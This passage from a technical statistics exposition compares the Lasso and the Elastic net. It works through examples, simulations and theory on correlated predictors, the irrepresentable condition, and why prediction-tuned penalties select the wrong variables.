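The first row shows the kind of fit the Lasso tends towards. Its coefficients are far from the best, but their errors cancel in the predictions because the measurements are near-copies of each other. In the second row each coefficient is off by less than 0.1, but the three errors in the first group all shift the predictions in the same direction, and the effect is larger because Z₁ varies a lot.

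If the rerun kept λ₂ at 0.5, the overshoot and the lost second factor probably account for most of the Elastic net's poor predictions. The last row suggests that a lighter squared penalty would reverse the result. With 100 observations, sampling error raises both figures in that row to about 0.02 and the first row's excess prediction error to about 0.06. Zou and Hastie include λ₂ = 0.01 in the grid they recommend searching by cross-validation. The general conclusion of Bratsberg and colleagues still holds, since the first two rows are clear examples of it, but the example does not show that a tuned Lasso predicts better than a tuned Elastic net.

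### Tuned comparisons

Zou and Hastie did tune both methods in their own simulations, using separate validation data, and the Elastic net predicted better in all four. The table gives medians over 50 data sets:

| Simulation | Relevant predictors | Error, Lasso | Error, Elastic net | Error, ridge | Selected, Lasso | Selected, Elastic net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 of 8 | 3.06 | 2.51 | 4.49 | 5 | 6 |
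| 2 | 8 of 8 | 3.87 | 3.16 | 2.84 | 6 | 7 |
| 3 | 20 of 40 | 65.0 | 56.6 | 39.5 | 24 | 27 |
| 4 | 15 of 40 | 46.6 | 34.5 | 64.5 | 11 | 16 |

The Elastic net's error was 13 to 26% below the Lasso's, but it was less consistently better at selecting variables. In the first simulation, where only three variables were relevant, the Elastic net typically kept six and the Lasso five. In the fourth, where 15 were relevant, the Elastic net kept 16 and the Lasso 11.

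The fourth simulation is structured like the six-measurement example, with three hidden factors and five near-copies of each. But in the simulation the outcome depends directly on the measurements, and Zou and Hastie gave all 15 a true coefficient of 3, so sharing weight equally within a group is exactly right. The result shows that the Elastic net does well when near-copies matter equally, but it doesn't show how often that is the case.

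They also compared the methods on the prostate-cancer data that Tibshirani had used, with 67 patients for fitting and 30 for testing. The average squared error on the test patients was 0.499 for the Lasso and 0.381 for the Elastic net, about 24% lower. The standard errors were 0.161 and 0.105, so this is weak evidence that the Elastic net predicts better. Each method kept five of the eight clinical measures, and four of the five were the same. The Lasso also kept the amount of benign enlargement, while the Elastic net kept capsular penetration, the spread of the tumour into the tissue around the prostate.

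Cross-validation chose λ₂ = 1,000 for the winning model. This divides every correlation between predictors by 1,001, so the Elastic net treats the predictors as almost uncorrelated. Each coefficient is then nearly the slope from a regression on that predictor alone, shrunk towards zero. Such a slope does not adjust for the other seven measures. The model may predict well, but it would be a mistake to read its coefficients as effects with the other measures held constant.

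A model that predicts better can also select many more variables. Bratsberg and colleagues fitted both methods to gene measurements from 289 breast-cancer patients to predict whether the cancer would spread. They scored each model by the chance that it ranks a random patient whose cancer spread above a random patient whose cancer did not, so guessing scores 0.5. The Elastic net scored 0.693 and used 859 genes on average, while the Lasso scored 0.654 and used only 26. They attribute the Elastic net's higher score mainly to this difference in size. They also prove that the Lasso can predict well from thousands of measurements of a few hidden factors.

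### When only one near-copy matters

In all the grouped examples so far, the near-copies were equally relevant. Suppose instead that the outcome y is the output of a heating controller wired only to thermometer x₁, and that the other two thermometers show almost the same temperature. The coefficients in the equation for y are then (1, 0, 0) for the first group, and these are also the best linear coefficients. An Elastic net that spreads the weight as (0.33, −0.33, 0.33) has a squared estimation error of 0.67, the same as the single-measurement Lasso fit has for this group in the original example.

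As λ₂ increases, more weight moves to the irrelevant copies. Suppose two standardised predictors have a correlation of 0.99 and true coefficients (1, 0), λ₁ is zero and the sample is very large. The irrelevant copy then receives a coefficient of 0.05 when λ₂ is 0.001, 0.25 when it is 0.01 and 0.47 when it is 0.1. More data would not correct this if λ₂ stayed fixed on this scale.

The Lasso does not reliably find the right copy either, at least in small samples. If the noise variance is 1 and the penalty is light, then with 100 observations it keeps only the relevant predictor about 50% of the time, both predictors 42% of the time and only the irrelevant one 8% of the time. With 1,000 observations it almost never drops the relevant predictor, but it still keeps the irrelevant one in about half of samples. The next table gives the average squared estimation error of this Lasso and of an Elastic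 net tuned so that it splits a combined weight of 1 equally:

| True coefficients | Observations | Lasso | Equal split |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | 100 | 0.32 | 0 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 1,000 | 0.10 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 100 | 0.37 | 0.5 |
| (1, 0) | 1,000 | 0.05 | 0.5 |

The Elastic net's coefficients reflect the true structure better than the Lasso's if the near-copies matter equally, but worse if only one of them matters. The Lasso's error is moderate in both cases and falls as the sample grows.

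Prediction error does little to distinguish the two cases. If the true coefficients are (1, 0), the equal split has an excess prediction error of only 0.005, and the fit (1, 0) has the same excess error if the true coefficients are (0.5, 0.5). It would take about 3,200 fresh observations for this difference to reach twice its standard error. Cross-validation on a few hundred observations may therefore choose a large or small λ₂ for reasons unrelated to which copies matter.

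Freijeiro-González, Febrero-Bande and González-Manteiga (2020), in *A critical review of LASSO and its derivatives for variable selection*, distinguish two ways correlation harms the Lasso. The Lasso may confuse relevant variables with unimportant ones that are highly correlated with them, and it loses information when it drops some of several highly correlated important variables. The Elastic net addresses the loss of information by sharing weight among correlated variables, but this does not help it tell relevant variables from unimportant ones. The Elastic net also has its own condition for support recovery.

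Other methods make the opposite assumption. *A Stable Lasso* (2025) contrasts methods that try to keep every relevant variable in a correlated group with the IILasso, which adds a penalty for selecting correlated variables together. This penalty would suit the heating controller but would be wrong for the fourth simulation. Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Accept-Reject Lasso*, argue that the Elastic net and several other Lasso variants cannot distinguish interchangeable variables from those that happen to be correlated in one data set. Their method divides the observations into clusters and fits a Lasso to each. If two correlated variables are often selected together within clusters, it keeps both, since each probably carries its own information. This can only work if the variables are less strongly correlated in some of the clusters.

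Geneticists often have to find a DNA variant that affects a trait among many near-copies that do not, because people tend to inherit neighbouring variants together. *Integration of Expression QTLs with fine mapping via SuSiE* describes narrowing the signal down to a small set of highly correlated candidates as more appropriate than naming a single variant. *Quantifying uncertainty and stability among highly correlated predictors* applies a similar idea to whole models. In a breast-cancer data set, the genes H3F3A and EIF5B have a correlation of 0.974, and IL1RN and IAPP have one of 0.994. The paper recommends reporting four two-gene models, each with one gene from each pair, because a single model with all four genes would be redundant. Unlike an Elastic net with four moderate coefficients, the four models show that the data do not establish which gene in each pair matters.

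An experiment that changes one copy alone can settle the question. Suppose someone warms thermometer x₁ by five degrees with a hand while the room's temperature stays the same. If the controller is wired to x₁, the outcome rises by 5, five times the noise's standard deviation. If the outcome depends on the room's temperature, as in the original example, it does not change. The Elastic net's coefficient of 0.33 implies a rise of about 1.7, which is wrong in both cases.

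## An irrelevant variable that resembles the relevant ones

In the heating-controller example, the Lasso often keeps a thermometer that is a near-copy of the relevant one, but its error falls as the sample grows. Other irrelevant variables stay in the model however much data the analyst collects, even if they don't closely resemble any single relevant variable. Zhao and Yu (2006), in *On Model Selection Consistency of Lasso*, showed this with three predictors. The first two, x₁ and x₂, are independent, and the third is mostly a blend of them:

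x₃ = (2/3)x₁ + (2/3)x₂ + (1/3)e

Here e is independent noise, and x₁, x₂ and e all have variance 1, so x₃ does too. The outcome depends only on the first two:

y = 2x₁ + 3x₂ + ε

The true coefficients are therefore (2, 3, 0). The correlation of x₃ with each relevant predictor is 0.67, well below the 0.99 of the near-copies. *Precision Lasso* (Wang, Lengerich and colleagues, 2018) suggests a genetic example in which x₁ and x₂ are mutations and x₃ is the level of a protein that reflects both. Someone planning an experiment might prefer to know about the mutations rather than the protein.

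### The Lasso with unlimited data

With unlimited data there is no sampling error, and the Lasso minimises

½ × prediction error + λ Σ|bⱼ|

(This λ equals the earlier penalty weight, the one used with RSS, divided by 2n.) At λ = 0.1 the solution is (1.7, 2.7, 0.3), which includes the irrelevant variable. The best fit without x₃ at this λ is (1.9, 2.9, 0). The noise variance adds the same amount to both objectives, so the table leaves it out:

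| Coefficients | Excess prediction error | Half the excess error | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1.9, 2.9, 0) | 0.02 | 0.010 | 0.48 | 0.490 |
| (1.7, 2.7, 0.3) | 0.03 | 0.015 | 0.47 | 0.485 |

The fit with the correct variables predicts better, but the Lasso does not select it because its penalty plus half its prediction error is higher. A coefficient of 0.3 on x₃ contributes the same amounts of x₁ and x₂ to the predictions as coefficients of 0.2 on each, so the swap lowers the penalty by 0.01. It also adds 0.1e to the predictions, which raises half the prediction error by only 0.005.

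No other λ gives the right set. For any λ below 2/3, the solution is (2 − 3λ, 3 − 3λ, 3λ), so the coefficient on x₃ is zero only when λ = 0. The Lasso selects x₂ and x₃ when λ is between 2/3 and 7/3, and only x₃ when λ is between 7/3 and 10/3. The irrelevant variable enters first because its covariance with the outcome is 3.33, compared with 2 for x₁ and 3 for x₂. Zhao and Yu found the same pattern in a simulated sample of 1,000 observations, where the Lasso selected x₃ first and never dropped it.

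If the true coefficients are instead (−2, 3, 0), the selected set is correct for every λ between 0 and 2. At λ = 0.1, for example, the solution is (−1.9, 2.9, 0). Any weight on x₃ would help to replace one nonzero coefficient but work against the other.

### The irrepresentable condition

The general rule follows from the Lasso's optimality conditions. On this scale, a predictor's covariance with the residual must be λ times the sign of its coefficient, or between −λ and λ if the coefficient is zero.

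Suppose the Lasso has found the true set S with the right signs. Write β_S and b_S for the true and fitted coefficients of these predictors, s for their signs (+1 or −1) and Σ_SS for their covariance matrix. The residual consists of ε plus the part of the signal that the Lasso lost by shrinking the coefficients, (β_S − b_S)'x_S. For the relevant predictors, the optimality conditions become

Σ_SS(β_S − b_S) = λs, so β_S − b_S = λ Σ_SS⁻¹ s

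Now take an irrelevant predictor xⱼ, and let Σ_jS be the row of its covariances with the relevant ones. Its covariance with the residual is

Σ_jS(β_S − b_S) = λ Σ_jS Σ_SS⁻¹ s

This must lie between −λ and λ, so λ cancels. The irrepresentable condition is that, for every irrelevant predictor,

|Σ_jS Σ_SS⁻¹ s| < 1

The row Σ_jS Σ_SS⁻¹ contains the coefficients from a regression of xⱼ on the relevant predictors. The condition limits the sum of these coefficients after each is multiplied by the sign of the matching true coefficient. In the three-variable example, both regression coefficients are 2/3. The sum is 4/3 when both true coefficients are positive, which violates the condition, and 0 when their signs differ.

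Zhao and Yu proved that if the sum stays below 1 by a fixed margin, the Lasso finds the right variables and signs with a probability that approaches 1 as the sample grows. This result assumes a fixed list of predictors and a λ that shrinks towards zero more slowly than 1/√n. They also proved a near-converse: if the condition fails, the probability does not approach 1, even with the best λ chosen for each sample in hindsight.

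In the three-variable example, this hindsight probability levels off at one half. In half of all samples, chance gives x₃ a slightly negative least-squares coefficient, and a narrow range of very light penalties then sets it to zero. With 1,000 observations and a noise variance of 1, the range typically runs from about 0.003 to 0.02. An analyst could not identify this range or know whether a given sample had one.

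An irrelevant variable can violate the condition even if it only weakly resembles the relevant ones. With ten uncorrelated relevant predictors that all have positive coefficients, a correlation of 0.11 with each is enough, since the correlations sum to 1.1. The ten predictors together explain only 12% of the irrelevant variable's variance.

A near-copy of a single relevant predictor, however, satisfies the condition. With a correlation of 0.99, the sum is 0.99, so the Lasso can eventually tell the right thermometer from its copy. But the margin is only 0.01, and *Factor-Adjusted Regularized Model Selection* (2016) points out that a margin close to zero makes it hard to select the correct model and estimate its coefficients accurately at the same time.

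Nobody can check the condition directly on real data, because it depends on which predictors are relevant and on the signs of their coefficients. Zhao and Yu give a stricter requirement that guarantees it, which is that with q relevant predictors, every correlation between predictors is smaller than 1/(2q − 1) by a fixed proportion. For ten relevant predictors, that limit is about 0.05. In a sample of 100, even unrelated variables typically have correlations of around 0.1, so few data sets would pass.

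The condition also holds when the correlation between predictors i and j is ρ^|i−j|, which falls quickly with distance. Tibshirani's first simulation had this structure, yet the Lasso rarely selected exactly the right predictors. Small samples, noise and the choice of λ can cause wrong selections even when no irrelevant variable closely resembles the relevant ones.

### How often random designs meet the condition

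Zhao and Yu drew 100 random covariance matrices for 32 predictors, five of them relevant, with coefficients (7, 4, 2, 1, 1). They generated 100 observations from each, with a noise variance of 0.1 so that the correlations would cause most failures. The condition failed in 67 of the 100 designs.

For each design they simulated 1,000 sets of outcomes and counted how often at least one λ gave the right variables and signs. The success rate was close to 100% when the largest sum was below 0.8 and low when the sum was above 1.3. The rate changed most steeply around 1. The theory concerns very large samples, but the threshold already appeared at 100 observations.

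They also examined how often random covariance matrices satisfy the condition when every true coefficient is positive:

| Relevant share of predictors | p = 8 | p = 16 | p = 32 | p = 64 | p = 128 | p = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One eighth | 100% | 93.7% | 83.1% | 68.6% | 43.0% | 19.5% |
| One quarter | 72.7% | 44.9% | 22.3% | 4.3% | <1% | 0% |
| One half | 33.8% | 8.9% | 1.3% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

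*In Defense of the Indefensible* (2017) repeated the exercise and found similar figures for small p. When an eighth of the predictors were relevant, however, it found 30.3% instead of 43.0% at p = 128, and 0% instead of 19.5% at p = 256. In any case, the exact percentages don't mean much for real data, because these matrices have the correlations that would arise by chance among p unrelated variables measured on only p observations.

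### Prediction needs only modest coefficients

Accurate prediction requires much less. The guarantees for the three goals differ as follows:

| Goal | What the true coefficients must satisfy | What the predictors must satisfy |
|---|---|---|
| Low prediction error | A modest sum of absolute values | Nothing about correlations |
| Low estimation error | Few non-zero values | Restricted-eigenvalue condition |
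| Support recovery | Few non-zero values, none of them too small | Irrepresentable condition |

Bratsberg and colleagues cite a simple bound on prediction error that holds for any set of predictors. The proof starts from the fact that the fitted coefficients b minimise the penalised objective, so they do at least as well on it as the true coefficients β:

RSS(b)/2n + λ Σ|bⱼ| ≤ RSS(β)/2n + λ Σ|βⱼ|

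Let D be the average squared difference between the fitted and true predictions over the n observations, and N the average of ε(b − β)'x. Substituting y = β'x + ε and cancelling the noise's own sum of squares leaves

½D ≤ N + λ Σ|βⱼ| − λ Σ|bⱼ|

For each predictor, take the average product of its values with the noise. N is at most the largest of these averages in absolute value, multiplied by Σ|bⱼ − βⱼ|. If λ is at least as large as that largest average, then N is at most λ Σ|bⱼ| + λ Σ|βⱼ|. The terms in b cancel, which gives

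D ≤ 4λ Σ|βⱼ|

The argument does not depend on correlations between predictors. A λ of about σ√(2 log p / n) is usually large enough, although Bratsberg and colleagues note that a smaller λ tends to be better when the predictors are highly correlated.

Statisticians call this a slow-rate bound because it shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n. With 1,000 predictors, a noise variance of 1 and true coefficients whose absolute values sum to 5, it is 2.35 at 1,000 observations and 0.235 at 100,000. It can also be very loose. In the three-variable example at λ = 0.1, the bound on excess error is 2, while the actual excess error with unlimited data is 0.03. The bound applies to predictions at the observed predictor values, so extending it to new observations requires a further argument.

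### Accurate coefficients with the wrong variables

By the excess-error identity, good prediction makes d'Σd small, where d = b − β is the vector of coefficient errors. It does not necessarily make d'd small, so accurate estimation also needs some limit on the correlation between predictors.

The Lasso cannot make errors in every direction. *Lasso-Type Recovery of Sparse Representations for High-Dimensional Data* (Meinshausen and Yu, 2009) begins its proof with the noiseless case. There, the true coefficients fit perfectly, so the Lasso moves away from them only if that lowers the penalty. Weight on irrelevant predictors raises the penalty, and only changes to the relevant coefficients can offset this increase. The absolute errors on the irrelevant predictors therefore cannot add up to more than those on the relevant ones. In the three-variable example at λ = 0.1, the errors sum to 0.3 on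 the irrelevant predictor and 0.6 on the relevant ones.

A restricted-eigenvalue condition requires d'Σd to be at least κd'd for every error vector of this kind, where κ is a positive number. (With noise, the allowed set of vectors is somewhat larger.) If q predictors are relevant, then without noise

½κ d'd ≤ ½d'Σd ≤ λ√q √(d'd)

and so the squared estimation error d'd is at most 4λ²q/κ².

Meinshausen and Yu use a closely related condition, which rules out strong linear dependence within any small group of predictors. When it holds with fixed limits, the squared estimation error is at most a constant times σ²q log p / n. Least squares given the true set in advance would improve on this rate only by the factor log p. Some such condition is unavoidable, because if two equally sparse coefficient vectors give identical predictions, no method can determine which one generated the data.

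The three-variable example satisfies their condition while violating the irrepresentable one. For λ below 2/3, its squared estimation error is 27λ²:

| λ | Coefficients | Squared estimation error | Excess prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 0.8, 1.8) | 12.1 | 2.0 |
| 0.1 | (1.7, 2.7, 0.3) | 0.27 | 0.03 |
| 0.01 | (1.97, 2.97, 0.03) | 0.0027 | 0.0003 |

As the sample grows, the analyst can use a smaller λ, and both errors go to zero. The selected set stays wrong, but the coefficient of x₃ becomes negligible. Meinshausen and Yu's guarantee is likewise weaker than correct selection. It says that, with high probability, the Lasso includes all the important variables, and any it includes wrongly have very small coefficients.

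An earlier version of the paper, *Lasso-type recovery of sparse representations for high-dimensional data* (2008), illustrates this with a signal made of two waves with nearly equal frequencies. The candidate predictors are waves of many frequencies, and the one halfway between the two true frequencies violates the irrepresentable condition. A periodogram, which plots the strength of the signal at each frequency, generally has its highest peak at this false frequency. The Lasso selects both true frequencies with high probability, but it can also select the false one.

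Meinshausen and Yu therefore suggest a second step that deletes variables with small coefficients. They prove that this recovers the true set of variables, provided the true coefficients are large enough. The step can fail when a true coefficient is small. If the true coefficients in the three-variable example were (2, 0.2, 0), the Lasso at λ = 0.05 would return (1.85, 0.05, 0.15). Deleting everything below 0.1 would remove the relevant x₂ and keep the irrelevant x₃.

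The Lasso may also select many irrelevant variables. Zhang and Huang (2008), in *The Sparsity and Bias of the Lasso Selection in High-Dimensional Linear Regression*, proved that the number of variables it selects is of the same order as the true number when the covariance matrices of all small groups of predictors have eigenvalues within a fixed range. Their condition neither implies the irrepresentable condition nor follows from it. When the largest of these eigenvalues is three times the smallest, their bound permits a selected set 14 times the size of the true one, or 140 variables where ten are relevant. Even for uncorrelated predictors, it permits a set six times the true size. These are upper limits, and the Lasso may do much better.

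### Small coefficients and random signs

As *Constraints and Conditions* (2016) notes, the irrepresentable condition keeps irrelevant variables out but does not ensure that the Lasso finds the relevant ones. The Lasso can miss them because it shrinks their coefficients by λ Σ_SS⁻¹ s, as derived above, and a true coefficient smaller than its shrinkage cannot stay in the model.

*Near-Ideal Model Selection by ℓ1 Minimization* (Candès and Plan, 2009) proves exact recovery for standardised predictors under conditions that include every non-zero coefficient exceeding 8σ√(2 log p / n). With 1,000 predictors, 1,000 observations and a noise variance of 1, this threshold is 0.94, so a one-standard-deviation change in a relevant predictor would have to shift the outcome by almost as much as the noise typically does. The paper also shows that slightly stricter assumptions can lower the threshold to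 nearly an eighth of this, or about 0.12.

Their result on correlation is more encouraging than Zhao and Yu's. They require that every correlation be below a constant divided by log p and that the true set not be too large. They also assume that the true set is chosen at random and that each coefficient has a random sign. The irrepresentable condition then holds with high probability, because random signs tend to make the terms in its sum cancel, as they did exactly for the true coefficients (−2, 3, 0).

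This assumption may be wrong for many real problems. If several risk factors all raise the chance of a disease, and an irrelevant measurement tends to be high when they are, all the terms have the same sign. Candès and Plan acknowledge that their guarantees cover most sparse models but not all.

### The Elastic net's condition

For the Elastic net, add ½λ₂Σbⱼ² to the objective and write λ₁ for the weight on the absolute penalty. Repeating the derivation gives the elastic irrepresentable condition, which Zhu, Adjakossa and colleagues (2021), in *Sign Consistency of the Generalized Elastic Net Estimator*, set beside the Lasso's:

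|Σ_jS(Σ_SS + λ₂I)⁻¹(s + (λ₂/λ₁)β_S)| < 1

where I is the identity matrix. Unlike the Lasso's condition, it depends on the sizes of the true coefficients as well as their signs, and the analyst can try to satisfy it by adjusting λ₁ and λ₂. Jia and Yu (2010), in *On Model Selection Consistency of the Elastic Net When p≫n*, proved that under further conditions it leads to correct selection even with far more predictors than observations. For those conditions to hold, n must grow faster than q log(p − q).

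Near-copies within the true set make Σ_SS almost impossible to invert, and the Lasso may then drop some of them. The Elastic net removes this difficulty by adding λ₂I, which is consistent with its success in simulations where all the near-copies were relevant.

The squared penalty does not help in the three-variable example. There the left-hand side of the condition is

(4/3 + (10/3)λ₂/λ₁) / (1 + λ₂)

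With λ₁ = λ₂ = 0.1, the expression is 4.2, much worse than the Lasso's 1.33. It can fall below 1 only if λ₁ exceeds 10/3, and a penalty that heavy sets every coefficient to zero. The Elastic net's coefficients after rescaling are (1.16, 2.16, 1.22), so the irrelevant variable x₃ gets more weight than x₁. The squared penalty shrinks large coefficients most, and x₃ can make up for the shrinkage of the coefficients on x₁ and x₂ because it resembles both variables.

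The Elastic net can exclude an imitator that the Lasso includes if the imitator would worsen the shrinkage of a large coefficient. Suppose we add an independent predictor x₄ with a true coefficient of 20, and x₃ also contains −0.2x₄, with the noise e reduced to keep the variance of x₃ at 1. For the Lasso, the sum is 2/3 + 2/3 − 0.2 = 1.13, so the condition fails. For the Elastic net with λ₁ = 0.1 and λ₂ = 0.05, the left-hand side is 0.76, which is below 1, so with unlimited data it selects exactly x₁, x₂ and x₄.

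That arrangement is rather special. Jia and Yu conclude from their examples that when the Lasso cannot select the true model, the Elastic net very likely cannot either.

Zhu and colleagues' simulation results are consistent with this. They gave the relevant predictors a correlation of 0.3 with each other and 0.5 with the irrelevant ones, which had correlations of 0.7 among themselves. The sum in the Lasso's condition is then 1.14 in the population with five equal relevant coefficients, and 1.35 with ten. In the simulated data, the conditions for both the Lasso and the Elastic net failed. When they used the known true set to choose the Elastic net's penalties, it still found all the relevant variables but also included irrelevant ones. Their alternative, which first transforms the predictors to remove the correlations, included fewer irrelevant variables.

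### Gene data

Wang and colleagues tested the irrepresentable condition on real measurements from 617 glioblastoma, 504 lung cancer and 595 breast cancer patients. For each cancer they used three kinds of data: the expression of 17,814 genes, 27,577 measurements of DNA methylation (chemical marks on DNA) and 4,201 measurements of microRNA (short molecules that regulate genes). They picked K variables at random, treated these as the true set and checked whether any other variable violated the condition. They did this 100 times for each of K = 1, 2, 5, 10, 50 and 100.

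In all nine data sets, at least one of the random sets violated the condition at every K. For K above 10, almost all of the random sets did.

The results at both ends of this range need careful interpretation. With one relevant variable (K = 1) and standardised predictors, only an almost exact copy of that variable can violate the condition as tested. The violations at K = 1 must therefore come from such copies or from differences in scale, since the Lasso favours variables with a larger scale.

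At K = 50, accidental correlations in a sample of 600 patients would make about 16 irrelevant genes violate the condition even if all 17,814 genes were unrelated. At K = 10 this would almost never happen, so violations with between two and ten relevant genes are better evidence that the biology itself, or the scaling of the data, causes them. Strong correlations were common, as six of the nine data sets contained at least one pair of variables with a correlation of 0.99 or more.

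A similar problem affects methods that use a Lasso-type penalty to infer which genes are directly linked in a network. In *On the inconsistency of ℓ1-penalised sparse precision matrix estimation*, Heinävaara, Leppä-aho and colleagues (2016) studied models with a structure that researchers often assume for gene regulation. All of these methods failed badly when some variables were nearly linear combinations of others, as x₃ is of x₁ and x₂.

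## Unrelated predictors: why the best penalty for prediction selects the wrong set

The Lasso can select the wrong variables even when the predictors are uncorrelated. In that case, the sum in the irrepresentable condition is zero, so with enough data some values of λ select exactly the true set. But analysts usually choose λ by cross-validation to minimize prediction error, and the λ that predicts best is normally too small to exclude every irrelevant predictor.

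### Soft thresholding

Suppose the predictors are exactly uncorrelated in the sample, and scale each one so that its squares sum to one. Write zⱼ for the least-squares coefficients. Then

RSS(b) = RSS(z) + Σ(zⱼ − bⱼ)²

With the Lasso penalty added, each coefficient has its own separate problem, so the earlier solution for a single predictor applies to each of them. Writing γ for λ/2, it is

bⱼ = sign(zⱼ) × max(|zⱼ| − γ, 0)

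Statisticians call this soft thresholding. The Lasso drops variables whose coefficients are smaller in size than γ and shrinks every coefficient it keeps by γ. Raising γ to remove noise variables therefore shrinks the real coefficients further.

On this scale, each zⱼ is the true coefficient plus an error δⱼ with standard deviation σ. As the sample size n increases, the relevant coefficients grow in proportion to √n, but σ stays the same. The excess prediction error, summed over the observed data points, is Σ(bⱼ − βⱼ)². This is also the squared estimation error, so here the best λ for prediction is also the best for estimation, but not for selecting the right set of predictors.

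All of this applies equally to the Elastic net, since its rescaled coefficients are identical to the Lasso's when the predictors are uncorrelated.

### One relevant predictor among d

Leng, Lin and Wahba (2006), in *A Note on the Lasso and Related Procedures in Model Selection*, studied d uncorrelated predictors of which only one is relevant. They proved that a Lasso tuned for the lowest prediction error selects the true set with probability 1/(2d), whatever the sample size. This probability is 25% for two predictors, 5% for ten and 0.5% for a hundred. They used the true coefficients to find the best λ for each sample, and cross-validation can only approximate that λ.

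For example, suppose the true coefficients are (10, 0, 0), σ is 1, and the errors in one sample are 0.5, 1.5 and −0.8. The least-squares coefficients are then (10.5, 1.5, −0.8).

| γ | Lasso coefficients | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (10.5, 1.5, −0.8) | 3.14 |
| 0.8 | (9.7, 0.7, 0) | 0.58 |
| 1.0 | (9.5, 0.5, 0) | 0.50 |
| 1.5 | (9.0, 0, 0) | 1.00 |
| 2.0 | (8.5, 0, 0) | 2.25 |

The Lasso selects the true set once γ reaches 1.5, but by then it has shrunk the relevant coefficient to 9. Lowering γ to 1 adds one noise variable with a small coefficient but halves the error. A stronger effect would not help, because every error in the table would be the same if the true coefficient were 1,000 instead of 10.

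The general proof works the same way. Suppose the true coefficient is positive, and let m be the largest absolute error among the irrelevant predictors. The selected set is correct only if γ is at least m, and the squared error is then (δ₁ − γ)². If δ₁ is at least m, setting γ = δ₁ removes the error and selects the correct set. If δ₁ is smaller than m, the estimate of the relevant coefficient is too small at γ = m. Moving γ slightly below m reduces the squared error in proportion to the move, while the irrelevant predictor that enters adds only the square of the move. The best γ is therefore below m, and the selected set is wrong.

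The Lasso therefore succeeds only when δ₁ is positive and larger in absolute value than every other error. Each of the d errors is equally likely to be the largest in absolute value, and that error is positive half the time, so this happens with probability 1/(2d).

Leng and colleagues found that with two predictors the probability is 1/4, whatever the correlation between them. The condition is still δ₁ > |δ₂|, which means that δ₁ + δ₂ and δ₁ − δ₂ are both positive. The two errors have equal variances, so their sum and difference are independent. Each is positive half the time, so both are positive a quarter of the time.

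With several relevant predictors, all strong enough to stay in the model, the same argument shows that selecting the right set requires their average error (in the direction of each coefficient's sign) to exceed m. This is harder to satisfy because the errors cancel when averaged. Leng and colleagues proved that for any number of relevant predictors, the probability of selecting the right set stays below a constant less than one that does not depend on n.

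### How many noise variables enter

Leng and colleagues also ran simulations with true coefficients of (1, 0) and (3, 1.5, 0, 0). They generated 100 data sets for each sample size at correlations of 0, 0.5 and 0.9 between neighbouring predictors. The ranges below cover the three correlations, and the relative error is the Lasso's squared error divided by that of least squares:

| n | Correct set, (1, 0) | Relative error, (1, 0) | Correct set, (3, 1.5, 0, 0) | Relative error, (3, 1.5, 0, 0) |
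|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 16–26% | 0.46–0.57 | 15–20% | 0.57–0.63 |
| 400 | 23–27% | 0.48–0.55 | 9–15% | 0.58–0.66 |
| 4,000 | 21–24% | 0.49–0.52 | 15–20% | 0.54–0.67 |

A hundred times more data did not improve selection. But the Lasso's squared error was about half to two thirds that of least squares, so an analyst interested in prediction would have been right to use it. Leng and colleagues say that they are not criticising the Lasso, and that prediction accuracy is the gold standard in most applications.

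In larger problems, most of the selected variables may be irrelevant. Suppose there are 1,000 uncorrelated predictors, ten of which have strong effects. The γ with the lowest expected error is about 1.95σ, and at that value the Lasso selects the ten relevant predictors and about 51 irrelevant ones. To have an even chance of excluding all the irrelevant ones, γ must be about 3.4σ, which raises the expected squared error from 61σ² to 125σ². These errors are summed over all observations, so with 10,000 observations the average excess prediction error rises from 0.6% to 1.2% of the noise variance. Many analysts would accept that increase for an even chance of excluding every irrelevant predictor, but cross-validation would not select the larger γ.

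Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2006), in *High-Dimensional Graphs and Variable Selection with the Lasso*, proved a similar result for a growing number of predictors. In their example, the predictors are independent and only one is correlated with the outcome. As n and p grow together, the penalty that is best for prediction selects the wrong set with probability approaching 1. Even if p is fixed, the chance of including noise variables does not go to zero.

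### Small effects that are better left out

Tuning for prediction can also cause the opposite error, omitting a variable with a real effect. Suppose a least-squares model has standardised predictors, and one more, uncorrelated with the rest, has true coefficient β. Estimating that coefficient adds σ²/n to the expected prediction error at the observed points, while leaving it out adds β². Omitting the predictor is therefore better for prediction whenever |β| is below σ/√n. With σ = 1 and 100 observations, that cut-off is 0.1, so a true coefficient of 0.08 adds 0.0064 to the expected error if omitted and 0.01 if estimated.

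*To Explain or to Predict?* (Shmueli, 2011) gives the general inequality for leaving out several predictors at once. Omission is more likely to improve prediction when the data are noisy, the sample is small, the omitted coefficients are small or the predictors are highly correlated. If the other predictors explain 90% of the variance of the omitted one, the cut-off rises from 0.1 to 0.32, because they carry most of the same information.

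Together, the omitted effects can explain much of the variance in the outcome. Fifty uncorrelated predictors with coefficients of 0.09 would account for 29% of it, yet with 100 observations least squares would predict better without them. Shmueli quotes Hagerty and Srinivasan's (1991) warning that we cannot validly infer that the model with the higher predictive accuracy is "truer".

A zero coefficient from the Lasso is similarly weak evidence that a variable has no effect. At the prediction-optimal γ in the example with 1,000 predictors, the Lasso drops an irrelevant predictor 95% of the time. But it also drops a predictor 83% of the time when the true coefficient is one standard error (σ/√n), and 48% of the time when it is two standard errors.

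### False discoveries early on the path

So far the predictors have been exactly uncorrelated in the sample, so if the real effects were strong enough, a heavier penalty could always remove the noise variables without dropping the relevant ones. But independent predictors have small chance correlations in any finite sample, and when many predictors are relevant, these correlations can prevent every λ from selecting the correct set.

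*False Discoveries Occur Early on the Lasso Path* (Su, Bogdan and Candès, 2015) simulated 1,010 observations on 1,000 independent predictors. Only 200 of them affected the outcome, each with a coefficient of 4, and the noise had a variance of 1. These effects are so strong that the 200 largest least-squares coefficients almost certainly belong to the 200 relevant predictors. But as the penalty decreased from a high value, the Lasso selected on average only about 32 relevant predictors before the first irrelevant one. By the time it had found all 200, on average 15% of its selections were irrelevant. In each of 100 runs, at least 22 irrelevant predictors entered before the last relevant one.

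Su and colleagues attribute this to "shrinkage noise", the part of the relevant predictors' effect that shrinkage leaves in the residuals. Shrinking 200 coefficients creates a lot of it, even if the outcome contains no noise, and some irrelevant predictors will be correlated with it by chance.

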